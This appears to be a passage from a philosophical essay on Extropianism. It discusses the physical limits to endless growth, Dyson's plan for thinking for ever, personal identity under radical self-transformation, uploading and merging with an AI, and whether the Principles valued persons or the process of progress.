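If the world economy grew by 2% a year for 8,000 years, it would become about 6 × 10^68 times as large as it is today (1.02^8,000). The galaxy contains about 10^70 atoms. After another 140 years at that rate, the economy would be about 10^70 times its present size, and each atom in the galaxy would have to support an economy as large as the whole world's today.

Expansion into space barely helps. If settlers left Earth in every direction at the speed of light, the volume they reached would grow with the cube of time. Its yearly growth rate would be three divided by the number of years elapsed, so it would fall below 2% after about 150 years.

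| Years from now | Size of economy at 2% (today = 1) | Volume reached at light speed (cubic light years) | Yearly growth of that volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 20 | 1.4 × 10^7 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 4 × 10^8 | 4.2 × 10^9 | 0.3% |
| 8,000 | 6 × 10^68 | 2.1 × 10^12 | 0.04% |

After 8,000 years, the settlers would not have reached the centre of the galaxy, which is about 26,000 light years away. Slower growth only postpones the problem. At 0.2% a year, the economy would multiply by 10^70 in about 81,000 years, less time than modern humans have existed.

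Energy runs short much sooner than atoms. At 2.3% annual growth, a typical rate for the past, energy use rises about tenfold each century. Humanity now uses about 2 × 10^13 watts and the Sun emits about 4 × 10^26, so people would need the Sun's entire output in about 1,300 years.

The best-known version of the calculation comes from inside the movement, in Robin Hanson's blog post *Limits to growth* (Hanson, 2009). The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* quotes him as starting from a world economy that doubles every fifteen years. Ten thousand years contain 667 such doublings, which multiply the economy by about 10^200. With 10^70 atoms in the galaxy and about 10^10 people alive today, each atom would have to support the equivalent of 10^140 people at today's standard of living. Hanson concluded that within a million years economic growth must fall below the rate at which population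 is able to grow, which is a Malthusian trap.

Business Insider's *Futurist economist predicts permanent slowdown within one million years* quotes Hanson's later book *The Age of Em*, where he wrote that a million more years at the last century's rates would mean growth by a factor of 10^3000. That figure is far too low. Even 2% a year gives about 10^8600, which would make his argument stronger.

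### Is there a limit to value?

The economist Bryan Caplan objected to counting atoms because economics "is about value, not matter" (Econlib, 2009). If people accept vivid virtual goods in place of real ones, he argued, a scarcity of atoms need not stop anyone from having everything they desire. Hanson answered with the figures above. In *Robin's Atoms* (Econlib, 2009), Caplan then asked him to imagine a universe containing one person and one virtual reality machine in which whatever the person thinks happens. If that person is satisfied with the machine, he asked, why not say that their standard of living is infinitely greater than ours?

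In a reply added to his post, Hanson doubted that virtual experience, however enjoyable, could be better by anything like the factor required. If life in the machine were really worth 10^140 times an ordinary life, a person would do well to give up an ordinary life for one chance in 10^139 of getting in. Hardly anybody would accept that gamble, which suggests that "infinitely greater" is a figure of speech. One of Caplan's readers argued that someone who satisfies their strongest desires first gets less from each later one, and that an endless series of shrinking gains can add up to a finite total.

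Hanson had once been closer to Caplan's view. In an earlier exchange about investing for the distant future, Yudkowsky pointed out that there aren't 10^100 atoms in the observable universe, and Hanson replied, "I know of no law limiting economic value per atom." Strictly speaking, that is still true. The philosopher Toby Ord made this point in a 2009 comment on Hanson's post, and a commenter on *This Can't Go On*, a later essay built on the same calculation, quoted him. Physicists conjecture that any region of space has only finitely many distinguishable states. If they are right, there is a maximum value the region can hold, but nobody knows what it is.

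Other replies rely on more room instead of more value. Unenumerated's *Staving Off Cosmic Malthus* (2009) proposes finding extra "room at the bottom" by storing information more densely than Hanson's count of atoms allows. *Can Growth Continue* borrows a point from the economist Paul Romer, that the number of possible combinations, such as molecules or DNA sequences, is astronomically large, so inventors have barely begun to explore them. That is a good reason to doubt that ideas will run out soon, but it doesn't mean that each new molecule will be 2% more useful than the last. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote *This Can't Go On*, argued on his blog Cold Takes that people who discovered how to arrange matter for the greatest value would probably come close to the maximum quickly, instead of improving by 2% a year for thousands of years. He added that he had never meant his calculation as a mathematical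 proof. It isn't one, but it does put the burden on anyone who expects steady percentage growth to last for 10,000 years.

### Dyson's plan for thinking for ever

Even if growth has to stop, life might continue. More quoted the physicist Freeman Dyson near the top of version 2.6 and recommended his book *Infinite in All Directions*. In a 1979 paper, *Time Without End*, Dyson had worked out how a society could think an infinite number of thoughts with finite energy.

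Dyson assumed that if a creature's temperature falls by half, it thinks half as fast and each thought needs half as much energy, so its power consumption varies with the square of its temperature. But the most heat a cold body can radiate falls with the cube of its temperature, so below a certain temperature the creature produces heat faster than it can get rid of it.

Dyson's solution was for the creature to hibernate, radiating heat all the time but thinking for only part of it. The fraction of time it spends awake falls in proportion to its temperature, so its average energy use varies with the cube of the temperature and its average rate of thought with the square. If the temperature falls in proportion to t^-0.4, where t is time, energy use falls as t^-1.2 and the rate of thought as t^-0.8. Over infinite time, the total energy used is then finite, but the total amount of thought is infinite.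 Any exponent between -1/2 and -1/3 gives the same result. Dyson estimated that a society as complex as present-day humanity could live for ever on about as much energy as the Sun radiates in eight hours.

Dyson's plan allows thought to continue forever, but it doesn't guarantee endless improvement. A mind with a fixed memory has a finite number of states and must eventually repeat itself. Dyson recognized this problem and suggested storing information in continuous quantities, such as the angles between distant objects, so that memory could grow slowly as the universe expanded.

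He also assumed that the universe would keep cooling towards absolute zero. In 1998 astronomers discovered that its expansion is speeding up. In 2000 the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman showed that if the acceleration lasts, distant galaxies will pass beyond a horizon from which no signal can ever arrive, so any civilisation can collect only a finite amount of matter and energy. The horizon also gives off faint radiation at about 10^-30 degrees above absolute zero, and no creature can usefully cool itself below that temperature. Erasing a bit of information therefore takes a minimum amount of energy. At that temperature, the whole mass of the Sun, converted to energy, would be enough to erase about 10^100 bits, which allows an enormous but finite number of thoughts.

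Krauss and Starkman argued that the plan fails even without acceleration, because quantum mechanics prevents a finite system from slowing down smoothly for ever and because a hibernating creature needs an alarm clock, which also uses energy. Dyson later accepted this for digital minds but maintained that a mind built on continuous quantities might survive in a universe whose expansion did not accelerate. In the universe that astronomers observe, the horizon is the greater obstacle, and only a future weakening of the acceleration would remove it.

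### How long can a life keep getting better?

An Extropian could give up endless economic growth and still hope for a life that keeps improving. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Continuous Improvement*, asked how long that improvement could last. He began with the "hedonic treadmill", people's tendency to get used to good fortune. In an early study, lottery winners were not significantly happier than average a few years, or even months, after winning. To outpace this tendency, a person's life would have to improve again before the last improvement became dull.

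How fast enjoyment must grow depends on the mind. According to Weber's law, people typically notice a change in a sensation only when it exceeds a certain fraction of what they already feel. If enjoyment works the same way, a fixed yearly gain would eventually be too small to notice, so enjoyment must grow by a percentage each year. Yudkowsky calculated, half-jokingly, that if pleasure is proportional to the mass of the chemicals released in the brain, 10% improvement a year would make those chemicals collapse into a black hole in under 1,200 years.

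A digital mind could instead store its pleasure as a number and increase that number. The standard 64-bit format for decimals goes up to about 10^308, enough for nearly 7,500 years of 10% annual growth, after which the mind could switch to a larger format. Yudkowsky did not know whether a larger number in memory would be a greater pleasure. If it would, he wrote, "we have got it made". The doubt is serious, because it would mean that changing a single bit could make someone's life 10^154 times happier.

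He therefore tried a more cautious assumption, that the value of a life grows with the cube of brain size. At 2% improvement a year, value grows a thousandfold in about 350 years, which requires a brain ten times larger. The observable universe has about 10^80 atoms, so a brain that began as one atom could grow tenfold 80 times before using them all, giving a maximum lifespan of about 28,000 years. A human brain already has about 10^26 atoms, which leaves 54 steps, or about 19,000 years, and only if one person gets the entire universe.

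Steady additions last far longer. After ten billion years, someone who added one present-day brain's worth of tissue every century would have a brain weighing about 140,000 tonnes, roughly as much as a large loaded ship. Yudkowsky thought that linear growth of this kind could continue until the end of the universe in many versions of cosmology, and that there would be room for children. If brains and population both grow linearly, their total grows with the square of time, and he expected physics to permit growth with the cube of time. A reader objected that the information a sphere can hold before it becomes a black hole grows only with its surface area, which would still allow growth with the square of time.

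Weber's law is again a problem. If the brain grows at a constant rate, a 10% improvement takes a tenth of the time already lived, so a person aged ten billion would wait a billion years for it. Their life would keep getting better, but they would rarely notice. Yudkowsky was willing to remove the part of the treadmill that pulls people back to a genetically set level of happiness. One of his readers refused, because they thought their own low set point was what made them create things. It is also unclear whether someone who had spent a million years rebuilding their brain and its pleasures would still be the same person.

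### What survives of the slogans

The rule that no limit is beyond question still holds, because even the case against endless growth depends on physics that may be incomplete. Market prices and invention can very probably overcome a shortage of copper or aluminium. But in version 2.6 More also says that new technologies and a free market "can remove resource constraints", which is true of particular constraints, one after another, though not of all of them together. His 2024 argument that the Earth is not a closed system has the same weakness, because it only moves the limit outwards, and the accelerating expansion of the universe sets a further limit.

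Boundless Expansion fails if it means growth at a steady percentage, which physics seems to rule out within about ten thousand years. If it means a wish to spread outwards without choosing a border in advance, people could pursue it for billions of years, until they reached the horizon. Perpetual Progress is easier to defend because progress can slow down, but taken literally it also fails. If the reachable universe has finitely many possible states, a sequence in which each state is better than the one before must end. The "unlimited" lifespan of 1996 has the same problem, which the "indefinite" lifespan of 1998 avoids.

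None of this is a reason to stop now. In *Can Intelligence Explode*, Marcus Hutter (2012) expected the laws of physics to prevent infinite growth in computing, but noted that today's computers are so far from the physical limits that reaching those limits would still transform the world beyond recognition. The wish behind the slogans may not require infinity. Yudkowsky hoped that physics would turn out to allow an endless life, but he said he wanted to live one more day and to want the same again tomorrow.

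## Would a person survive unlimited self-transformation?

Even if physics allowed a life to keep improving forever, the person who began it might not survive to benefit. Extropians who follow the principle of Self-Transformation keep remaking themselves because they want to be wiser, healthier and longer-lived. If enough improvement replaces them with somebody else, they gain nothing from it. The improvement could then be valued only for the new person's sake or for its own. In a prize-winning essay on brain enhancement, quoted by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher Susan Schneider asks, "Are you perhaps merely planning for the well-being of your successor?"

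Max More had already worked out an answer in his 1995 doctoral dissertation, which he later posted online as *The Diachronic Self* (More 2014). The dissertation is about what makes a changing person the same person over time.

### Parfit's chain

More began from the work of the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a person is nothing more than a brain, a body and a linked series of physical and mental events. On this view, which philosophers call reductionism, there is no soul and no further fact about who someone is.

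Parfit's account, which More sets out in *The Diachronic Self, Chapter 1* (2014), uses two relations, connectedness and continuity. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention or still holding an old belief, and it comes in degrees. It is strong if the number of links that hold over a day is at least half the number in almost anyone's ordinary life. Continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connections. A woman of eighty may share few memories or aims with the girl she was at five, but strong connections from each day to the next join them, so they are the same person. Parfit adds that the chain must have the right kind of cause and that no one else can be continuous with the same earlier person.

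Parfit found it a relief to stop believing in a deeper self. *So It Goes* quotes him comparing that belief to a "glass tunnel" with darkness at the end. When he gave up the belief, the walls disappeared, and his own death seemed less bad.

Max More accepted Parfit's account of identity but not his view that it makes death less bad. He pointed out that when biologists stopped believing that living things contained a vital force, nobody concluded that those things were not alive. Likewise, he argued, someone who stops believing in a soul still has all the values, plans and attachments that made life worth continuing, so they would lose as much by dying as they would have before.

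### What More changed

Parfit mentioned memories, intentions, beliefs and desires, and left room for other links without ranking them. More (2014), in *The Diachronic Self, chapter 3*, added dispositions, abilities, values and projects, and argued that some kinds count for far more than others. He ranked memory lowest and everyday beliefs just above it. If a timid man with no interest in politics woke up with all of Winston Churchill's memories, More thought a small part of Churchill would have survived, but not Churchill himself, because the man would interpret the memories through his own character. He also thought someone who lost every memory but kept their character and aims would still be the same person.

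Dispositions such as generosity or suspicion count for much more, because they last and shape other traits. A hostile person makes others wary, which confirms his low opinion of them. Values and projects count most. To distinguish values from desires, More borrowed a thought experiment from the philosopher Stephen White, in which a pill lets you add, delete or adjust your own desires. An alcoholic may give in to his craving every evening, yet he would delete it because it conflicts with his wishes to be healthy, keep his job and stay married. His values are the desires he would keep because many of his other desires support them, together with his firmest commitments. Projects are long-term plans that organise those values, and they explain why a person does one thing this year and something quite different the next.

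More also separated how much of a person survives from how much that person should care about the future. He read Parfit as caring about his later stages roughly in proportion to their connectedness with him now. More asked the reader to imagine two futures, several decades away, each with 40% of their present traits remaining. In one, they have lost what they dislike about themselves and gained abilities they always wanted. In the other, they have lost their good nature and their skills have declined. The connectedness is the same in both, but almost anybody would sacrifice more today for the first future self.

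More, who called his view Transformationism, gave three reasons for caring about a later stage of oneself more than connectedness alone would justify. A person may value their life as a whole, expect to come closer to their ideal self, or have made self-transformation a central project. Such a project speeds up the loss of other traits. But it partly makes up for that loss because it is itself a lasting trait, as are the curiosity and tolerance of uncertainty that go with it.

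In *The Diachronic Self, chapter 4* (2014), More proposed that a person survives only as long as change stays within their capacity to assimilate it. The person need not have chosen the change, since More notes in *the diachronic self contents* (2014) that integrating a modification "does not require choosing the mods". He offered his rule as an alternative to Parfit's, which requires at least half the usual psychological links to hold from one day to the next. More objected that this was arbitrary, since Parfit could as well have chosen three hours or seven months instead of a day. Someone who lost 40% of their traits every day would pass Parfit's test, yet have only about an eighth of the original ones after four days. More doubted that anyone could survive this intact unless the changes left their core values mostly alone. He declined to name a percentage, so his rule is more realistic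 than Parfit's but harder to apply.

### A tenth of a person every decade

Suppose a woman of thirty replaces a tenth of her traits every ten years for a thousand years. The second column of the table shows how her original traits dwindle if she picks which ones to replace at random. More refused to put numbers on his weights, so the third column is only an illustration. It assumes that her values and long-term projects are few but carry half the total weight, and that she never replaces them.

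| Years | Original traits left, chosen at random | Weighted connectedness if she keeps her values and projects |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 95% |
| 100 | 35% | 67% |
| 300 | 4% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 0.003% | 50% |

On Parfit's account she survives in both cases. Even if she makes a decade's changes in one day, about nine tenths of her links hold over that day, and the rule requires only half. But if she picks at random, she will have hardly any direct links at 1,030 to the woman she was at 30. As More reads him, Parfit cared no more about a wholly unconnected later stage of himself than about another person. On that view, the younger woman would have no special reason to save money for the older one.

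More also concludes that she survives, provided that she absorbs each round of changes before starting the next. He wrote that he would survive even if connectedness eventually fell to zero, though he would prefer to keep some. Whether she should care about the distant woman depends mostly on which traits she replaces. If she keeps her values and the project of improving herself, she has plenty of reason to care. If her values go too, she can still look forward at each stage to the next, but at the first stage she may find nothing to admire in the last. More acknowledged this difficulty, writing that it may make little sense to value a very long life as a whole, because nobody can picture what they will want so far ahead. He suggested reading "a whole life" as the longest stretch within present human experience. So the woman of thirty has good reason to begin the first several decades of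 her plan, but any reason to want the last few centuries will mostly belong to her later selves.

A person would survive better on More's theory if she added traits instead of replacing them. He measured connectedness by how much of the earlier person remains, not by how much of the later person she makes up. If she grew by a tenth each decade and lost nothing, all her original traits would remain after a thousand years, though they would make up only about one part in 14,000 of the whole. More welcomed this prospect and wanted his present self to be a small part of someone "magnificently grander". Memories, however, are subject to what *Deconstructing Deathism* calls dilution. As a life lengthens, any given experience comes to mind less often, until it has in practice dropped out of the self. The essay suggests tolerating this or scheduling regular reviews of one's personal archives. Dilution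 is a smaller problem for More because he gave memory so little weight.

On a bodily view of identity, her survival doesn't depend on her traits. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* describes one such view, animalism, which holds that each of us is a human animal. The textbook chapter *Personal identity* attributes another, based on the continuity of the body, to the philosopher Bernard Williams. If the woman changes herself by study, therapy and drugs, the same animal lives for a thousand years, so she survives however little of her character remains. She would also survive if all of it vanished overnight. But if she swaps her brain tissue for electronics, the animal will at some point cease to exist, and so will she. On a bodily view, then, her survival depends on how she changes herself, which doesn't matter to Parfit or More as long as the mind works in the same way.

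More argued that a body matters only for what it enables a person to do. If an implant replaced his failing retinal cells and he saw exactly as before, he would have lost nothing of himself. He granted that someone might reasonably prefer to keep their original body, as a collector prefers an original Leonardo sketch to a perfect copy, but thought this preference had no bearing on whether they would survive without that body. His argument won't persuade an animalist, because his dissertation openly assumes the psychological view. When he imagined a critic asking why memories and desires should count while a nose does not, he answered that it was a brute fact.

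James Hughes, who wrote the history of transhumanist politics cited earlier, drew the opposite lesson from the same starting point. In the subtitle of *The Illusiveness of Immortality* (2004), Hughes claimed that the longer we live, the more we will realise "there's no 'self' living" our lives. In *Transhumanism and Personal Identity* (2013), he complained that transhumanism had yet to grapple with the scientific case against a lasting self. That complaint is unfair to More, who had accepted much of the case in 1995. But More thinks a person without a fixed core can still shape their life by adopting plans and principles and sticking to them.

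### Uploading

More (1994), in *The Terminus of the Self*, argued that a person could survive uploading even if the scan destroys the brain. He held that the information specifying the person is what has to survive. While that information is in storage, the person is not alive, but not dead either, because someone could still restore them. He called such people "deanimate", a category that also includes cryonics patients whose brains are well enough preserved. More (2013), in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, was more guarded, writing only that the same mind "might persist" if synthetic parts gradually replaced a person's neurons.

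More's main argument came from Parfit. In one case, a surgeon replaces a patient's brain with an exact replica over a hundred operations, a hundredth at a time. In another, the surgeon removes all the parts before inserting any replicas. The patient is unconscious throughout and ends up with the same new brain either way. More asked how the order of the steps could make the difference between life and death. This is a good argument against anyone who has no reason for accepting the gradual operation but rejecting the sudden one. An animalist does have a reason, since an animal in a hundred pieces has stopped living, whatever the surgeon builds afterwards.

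More thought a person could survive through very indirect causes. He imagined a group in the year 2330 who trace the physical effects of Francis Bacon's life back through time and rebuild him. He counted the result as Bacon, because Bacon's own character explains why the new man is as he is. If atoms fell into the same arrangement by chance, More held, the result would be someone exactly like Bacon but not Bacon himself.

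A scanner that leaves the brain intact causes more trouble. The woman walks out of the clinic while an upload with all her memories and values starts up inside. Both are continuous with her, so Parfit's ban on rivals means that neither is her, even though the woman who walked out has only been scanned. More discussed the philosopher Robert Nozick's alternative, that a person is whoever continues them most closely. On that view she is the woman who walked out, at least for now. But if that woman died an hour later, the upload might become her, and it is strange for its identity to depend on somebody else's death. More's best reply is Parfit's own, that the woman cared about someone with her values and plans living on, and the scan has given her two such people. On a bodily view the problem doesn't arise. She is the woman who walked out, the upload is a copy, and a scanner that destroyed her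 brain would kill her.

Parfit's rule has another weakness when minds run at different speeds. Hans Moravec, whom More cited, expected that uploaded minds might run thousands to millions of times faster than brains. At a million times the speed, the woman's thousand years of self-transformation would take just under nine hours. If Parfit's "day" means a day by the clock, she would fail his test within a day, even though she experienced the changes at the same pace as before. More's test avoids this problem because a faster mind can also absorb changes faster.

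The philosopher Nicholas Agar objected to uploading in *Humanity's End* (2010) by adapting Pascal's wager. John Searle has argued that a computer running a program only simulates thought. If Searle is right, people who upload themselves die, and a mindless machine takes their place. If he is wrong, they gain a great deal, but by then medicine could probably have given them much of it. Agar concluded that a rational person would not take the risk.

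In his dissertation, More strongly doubted Searle's view but admitted that if it were true, some workings of the brain would matter to identity in themselves. His theory also doesn't require anyone to hurry, and he wrote that he would always prefer a proven medical treatment to the chance of a future reconstruction. So he could accept Agar's advice for a healthy person with good alternatives but reject it for someone about to die, who has little to lose.

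### Merging with an AI

Now suppose that the woman joins her brain to an AI, and that the AI supplies 99% of the resulting mind. In *The Future of the Mind*, Schneider (2019) described the idea that people should merge with AI to keep up with it as a common misunderstanding. In her example, a person gets a chip to improve working memory, adds another years later to connect to the internet, and then keeps adding more. Schneider asked, "At what point will you even be you?" She had argued in her 2008 paper *Future Minds* that even a keen technophile should regard such radical changes as undesirable, because they do not really enhance the person who chooses them.

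More would not have to name the point at which one person replaces another, because he thought that becoming someone and being replaced by someone lie on a spectrum with a blurred middle. He could add that the woman's 1% share doesn't prove she is gone, since all her traits might still be there. An adult is also mostly made of things that the infant never had.

But More's conditions for what counts as part of a person are stricter than this reply suggests. A forklift truck is not part of its driver, even if the driver would starve without it, because someone else could easily provide everything it needs from the driver. Muscles are part of a person because they and the rest of the body sustain and regulate each other. More imagined a powered exoskeleton for someone whose muscles had wasted away. It would be a tool if it were only strapped on. If it were wired into the nervous system, there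 would be some case for calling it part of the wearer, and the case would be complete once it also grew stronger with exercise. In his similar example of a brain implant, nerve cells grow into the device, its owner learns to use it by trial and error, and eventually nobody could remove it without damaging both the implant and the brain.

More also required that nobody else's use of the part interfere with the owner's. Conjoined twins can share a heart because it serves both of them. An AI that a company retrains whenever it likes, or that takes instructions from others, would probably fail this test. An AI that supplied nearly all of the woman's mind but would work equally well without her would also fail the test of mutual dependence. By More's criteria, such a system would not have become part of her and might instead have absorbed her.

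His Churchill example supports the same conclusion. If the combined mind merely stored the woman's memories and consulted them now and then, a small part of her would have survived inside somebody else. She would have a much stronger claim to survive if her values governed what the whole mind did. One of More's measures of how central a trait is to someone is whether it prevails over conflicting traits, so the test is whether her aims prevail when they conflict with the AI's original aims. Parfit's account helps less, because a chain of strong connections could link her to the combined mind even as her influence on it shrank almost to nothing. If the AI had been a person beforehand, a second chain would link it to the combined mind, which could not be identical with both of them. On a bodily view, she survives as long as her body lives, like a patient with a pacemaker, and dies with it, even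 if the AI never notices the difference.

The pace of change also matters. More said explicitly that a sudden improvement can end a person as surely as a massive stroke can. A merger over decades, in which the woman absorbed each addition and continued to be guided by her values, could therefore preserve her, while the same merger in an afternoon would probably replace her. Schneider's objection succeeds against the sudden merger, but against the gradual one it depends on a rival theory of what persons are.

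### Would she still want what she wanted?

Agar's further argument doesn't depend on whether the person survives. He defined radical enhancement as raising important abilities far beyond what is currently possible for human beings. He argued that what is worth having depends partly on one's species, so experiences and relationships that humans rightly value may mean little to a radically enhanced being. On this view, the woman could live for a thousand years but no longer care about the things she had wanted to live for.

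More would reply that people choose their ideal selves by the values they already have. Someone who prizes honesty will not set out to become a liar, and "your 'values' are not your values if you would do away with them". This argument works for a single change but is much weaker over a hundred, because More also thought that no commitment is beyond revision. A person who resolves never to lie to friends may come to see that kindness sometimes requires it, and each later revision may be just as sensible, until little of the original outlook is left. More accepted something close to this when he discussed Parfit's example of a young revolutionary who fears growing into a contented supporter of the status quo. More agreed that the older man would be the same person but would lack what the young man cared about in surviving.

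The philosopher Raymond Martin imagined a quick, safe operation that would turn you into the person you most want to be but erase many of your memories. The greater the change, the more you would forget, and a drastic enough change would end your existence. Martin believed that most people would choose the operation anyway, which would show that they care more about becoming their ideal than about surviving. More answered that most of them would in fact survive, since they would lose mainly memories and keep their values. But he conceded that some people, possibly many, would agree to be replaced by a better self. He took this to show that people care most about the continuation of their values, and only then about their identity as a whole. He also wondered whether responsibility for past actions might follow a person's values after the person was gone. But someone else can hold the same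 values, so a person who cares most about them has some reason to welcome a successor who would advance them further.

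## Did the Principles value persons or the process of progress?

Someone who would step aside for a better successor no longer treats progress as a benefit to themselves. Whether an Extropian ought to think this way depends on what the Principles ultimately value. There are four candidates:

- People now alive, meaning particular individuals such as More and the members of the Extropians list.
- Persons of any kind. A person, in this sense, is a being with a self-aware point of view and plans of its own, whatever its material. An upload, an alien or a machine could qualify.
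- The human species, which can outlive all its present members.
- Extropy itself, meaning intelligence, order, vitality and the capacity to improve, in whatever system they occur.

In ordinary life, what benefits one of the four tends to benefit the others. A new vaccine, for example, helps people now alive, who are both persons and humans, and makes their society more capable. In the futures that Extropians liked to discuss, a change could benefit one of the four but not the others.

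| Future | People now alive | Persons of any kind | Human species | Extropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine ends ageing, then all progress stops | flourish | flourish | survives | stops growing |
| Everybody uploads and no biological humans remain | survive | flourish | ends | grows |
| People die of old age and their descendants live much as we do | die | continue | survives | stays level |
| Conscious machines replace humanity | die | flourish | ends | grows |
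| Machines with no inner life replace humanity | die | none left | ends | grows |

The uploading row is based on More's belief that a person can survive uploading. The species survives only in the examples where extropy stays the same, but this pattern comes from the choice of examples. Ordinary humans could in principle increase extropy by spreading across the galaxy.

Of the things the Principles might have valued, the human species is the weakest candidate. In version 2.6, More recognises its "unique place", but he attributes this uniqueness to its opportunity to push evolution further. In version 3.0, he calls humanity "a transitory stage in the evolutionary development of intelligence". In his 2013 essay *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, the fullest later statement of his views, he writes more bluntly that transhumanists do not regard human nature as an end in itself or as having "any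 claim on our allegiance".

The Principles can be read in two ways. On a person-centred reading, progress matters because it is good for persons, either those now alive or persons generally. On a process-centred reading, the growth of extropy matters in itself, and persons matter because that growth happens through them.

### The case for process

Version 2.6 defines extropianism as "the philosophy that seeks to increase extropy". Max More does not say whose extropy, or for whose sake. Anyone who took the definition literally would judge a change only by whether it increased total extropy.

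Lyle Burkhead, who had asked More for the units of extropy, also asked whether Extropians would increase the listed quantities "no matter what", and why that should be axiomatic. He asked too whether More's ethics, logic and aesthetics would all depend on the need to increase them. More answered that they would not, because extropianism had never claimed to be a complete philosophy. He described it as a set of values, meant in part to explain why those values were desirable. His answer counts against the literal reading, since an ultimate good would need no further explanation.

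More's account of history, in which mindless matter leads by stages to human thought, is better evidence that the Principles valued the process. He writes that Extropians seek to "sustain and quicken this evolutionary process of expanding extropy", advancing evolution to "new peaks" and into "ever higher forms". In this account, each carrier of intelligence prepares the way for a more capable one. Early fish gained nothing from having mammals as distant descendants, and nothing in the account itself explains why humans should gain more from the next stage.

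Explaining how minds arose does not settle what is good about them. Somebody can be glad that evolution produced large brains because they let creatures enjoy music, and can want better brains for the same reason. Although More admired the direction of evolution, he rejected much of its method, since he wanted to abolish ageing and restrain the urges evolution had left in people.

In 2003 More dropped the definition of a philosophy that seeks to increase extropy, but he kept evolutionary language such as "new peaks". In 1996 he had written that science and technology should remove the barriers to "our extropian objectives", and in 2003 he changed the phrase to "the unfolding of extropy". The 2013 essay repeats his 1990 definition of transhumanism as a family of philosophies that seek to continue and accelerate the evolution of intelligent life beyond its human form. That definition requires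 "life-promoting principles and values" as guides, which leaves room for persons but does not mention them.

Some members held the process-centred view openly. In February 1997 Anders Sandberg told the list that he considered complex, diverse systems a fundamental good, though he admitted that this basis for his ethics was "completely arbitrary". By this standard the Earth's biosphere was very valuable, and since Sandberg wanted to spread life through the universe, he described Extropians as very radical environmentalists in the long run. He did not claim to speak for everyone on the list, which he said had "a free market for ethics", but he thought most members would agree that extropic systems were valuable.

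In *Ethical Groundings*, Yudkowsky (1997) replied the next day with a system he had tried out before he heard of extropy. Its basic good was new ideas, so a second copy of an idea added nothing. He proposed new ideas as the substance of extropy, although his own goal had since become reaching the Singularity. He disagreed with Sandberg about ecosystems, arguing that an ecology is so much less complex than a single human brain that he would happily destroy a biosphere without sentient life to save one person. He also suspected that whatever gives life meaning requires consciousness.

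Half of this apparent defence of persons rests on the process of progress. If a human outranks a forest because a brain is more complex than an ecology, then a machine with a more complex mind outranks the human. Only the remark about consciousness gives a reason to value persons as such, and that reason applies equally to a conscious machine.

Outside the movement, Vidal and Delahaye defend a systematic version of the process-centred view in *Universal Ethics*, one more definite than anything More committed himself to. They propose organised complexity as an intrinsic value that any intelligent being could adopt, including intelligent machines and extraterrestrials. Their examples include books and works of art as well as living beings. Such an ethic gives no special value to having a point of view, so a galaxy full of intricate, unconscious machinery could rank very highly.

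### The case for persons

The Extropians' interest in long life is hard to explain if the Principles valued the process of progress rather than persons. Extropy can grow while individuals die, as it did throughout the history that More describes. He does argue that longer lives would benefit society by making people wiser and less reckless with resources. That could justify living for centuries, but it hardly justifies freezing the dead. Cryonics makes sense for people who want particular individuals to live again, but if the aim were to increase total extropy, the money for preserving one patient would do more good in a laboratory or a school.

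More told The Observer (1995) that Extropians should protect the environment because they planned to live a long time and to come back to Earth after going into space. They were not worried about their children and grandchildren, he said: "It's ourselves." The Extropy Institute took the same attitude to overpopulation in its FAQ. Even if population growth became a serious problem, the Institute would find it unacceptable to let ageing continue as a remedy. It compared this to refusing to treat a child's toothache because she might then eat too much.

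Self-direction is also easier to explain if persons matter. In version 2.6 More says that Extropians live by their own judgment, and he rejects coercion even for "the purported 'good of the whole'". Anyone who valued only the whole would have to allow some sacrifice of individuals to it. But the reason he gives is that coercion has bad consequences, because it breeds ignorance and destroys responsibility. He also recommends spontaneous orders partly because they are "especially conducive to Extropian goals". In the 1996 text More therefore defends liberty both for the sake of persons and as a means to progress, and he never separates the two.

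The posthumans described at the end of the document are persons too. More writes that "we who have become transhuman" will transform ourselves into them, so they are not a new species that takes over.

More later moved further in this direction. In version 3.0 he says that transhumanists, like humanists, favour values centred on "our well being". He adds that Extropians do not pursue technological advance for its own sake, that tools should suit people rather than force people to adapt to them, and that improving society "must respect the individual". The 2003 note on the word "extropy" goes furthest. There extropy is a metaphor for everything that contributes to our flourishing, which makes flourishing the end and extropy a name for the means. More's later talk *Apotheosis and Perpetual Progress* lists well-being among the things extropy stands for, beside order, information and intelligence.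 Well-being does not appear in any of the definitions in the four versions from 1992 to 2003.

In the later versions, the evidence favours persons over the process of progress, but the 1996 text is divided. Its definition and its history of the universe favour the process, while its rules for living favour persons but can be followed without settling which comes first.

### Happy people who stop improving

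Imagine a town of ten thousand people who have stopped ageing. They are healthy, fond of one another and busy with gardens, music and chess. After a century of debate they decide they have improved enough, and for the next thousand years nobody invents anything or becomes wiser.

A process-centred Extropian would be disappointed in the town, but how much depends on the definition of extropy. In 1996 extropy was a measure of intelligence, vitality and so on, and by that definition the town keeps a large stock of it but fails to add more. In 2003 More made the "drive for improvement" part of extropy, so by that definition the town has lost some of what it had. In 2013 he called extropy "a process of perpetual progress, not a static state", which would mean that the town has none.

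On a person-centred reading, something has gone wrong only if the townspeople are less well off than they believe. Max More could answer that they are, because growth is part of a good life. His 2013 explanation of why death is bad supports this answer. He writes that death is bad because it ends our ability "to experience, to create, to explore, to improve, to live", not because it is a painful state to be in. Improvement is one of five abilities on this list, and the townspeople still have experience and perhaps creation, so on this account their lives lack something but are not worthless.

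More's writing about such people is scornful but tolerant. In version 2.6 he calls stagnation unworthy of Extropians, who choose "transformation over torpor", and he denies that self-esteem can mean being satisfied with oneself. But from 1998 he wrote that individuals decide for themselves in what ways "to change or to stay the same". In the FAQ he added that an elite who compelled people to adopt a technological augmentation would violate the Principles. The townspeople may therefore stop, provided that anyone who wants to leave can do so. More does not say whether their choice is bad for them or bad for the universe. The two readings differ on this point, because someone who thinks the choice is bad for the universe has a reason to regret it even if the townspeople never will.

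### One person for a large gain

Suppose a scientist could discover how to double everybody's intelligence, but only by killing one person with a rare mutation, who refuses to take part.

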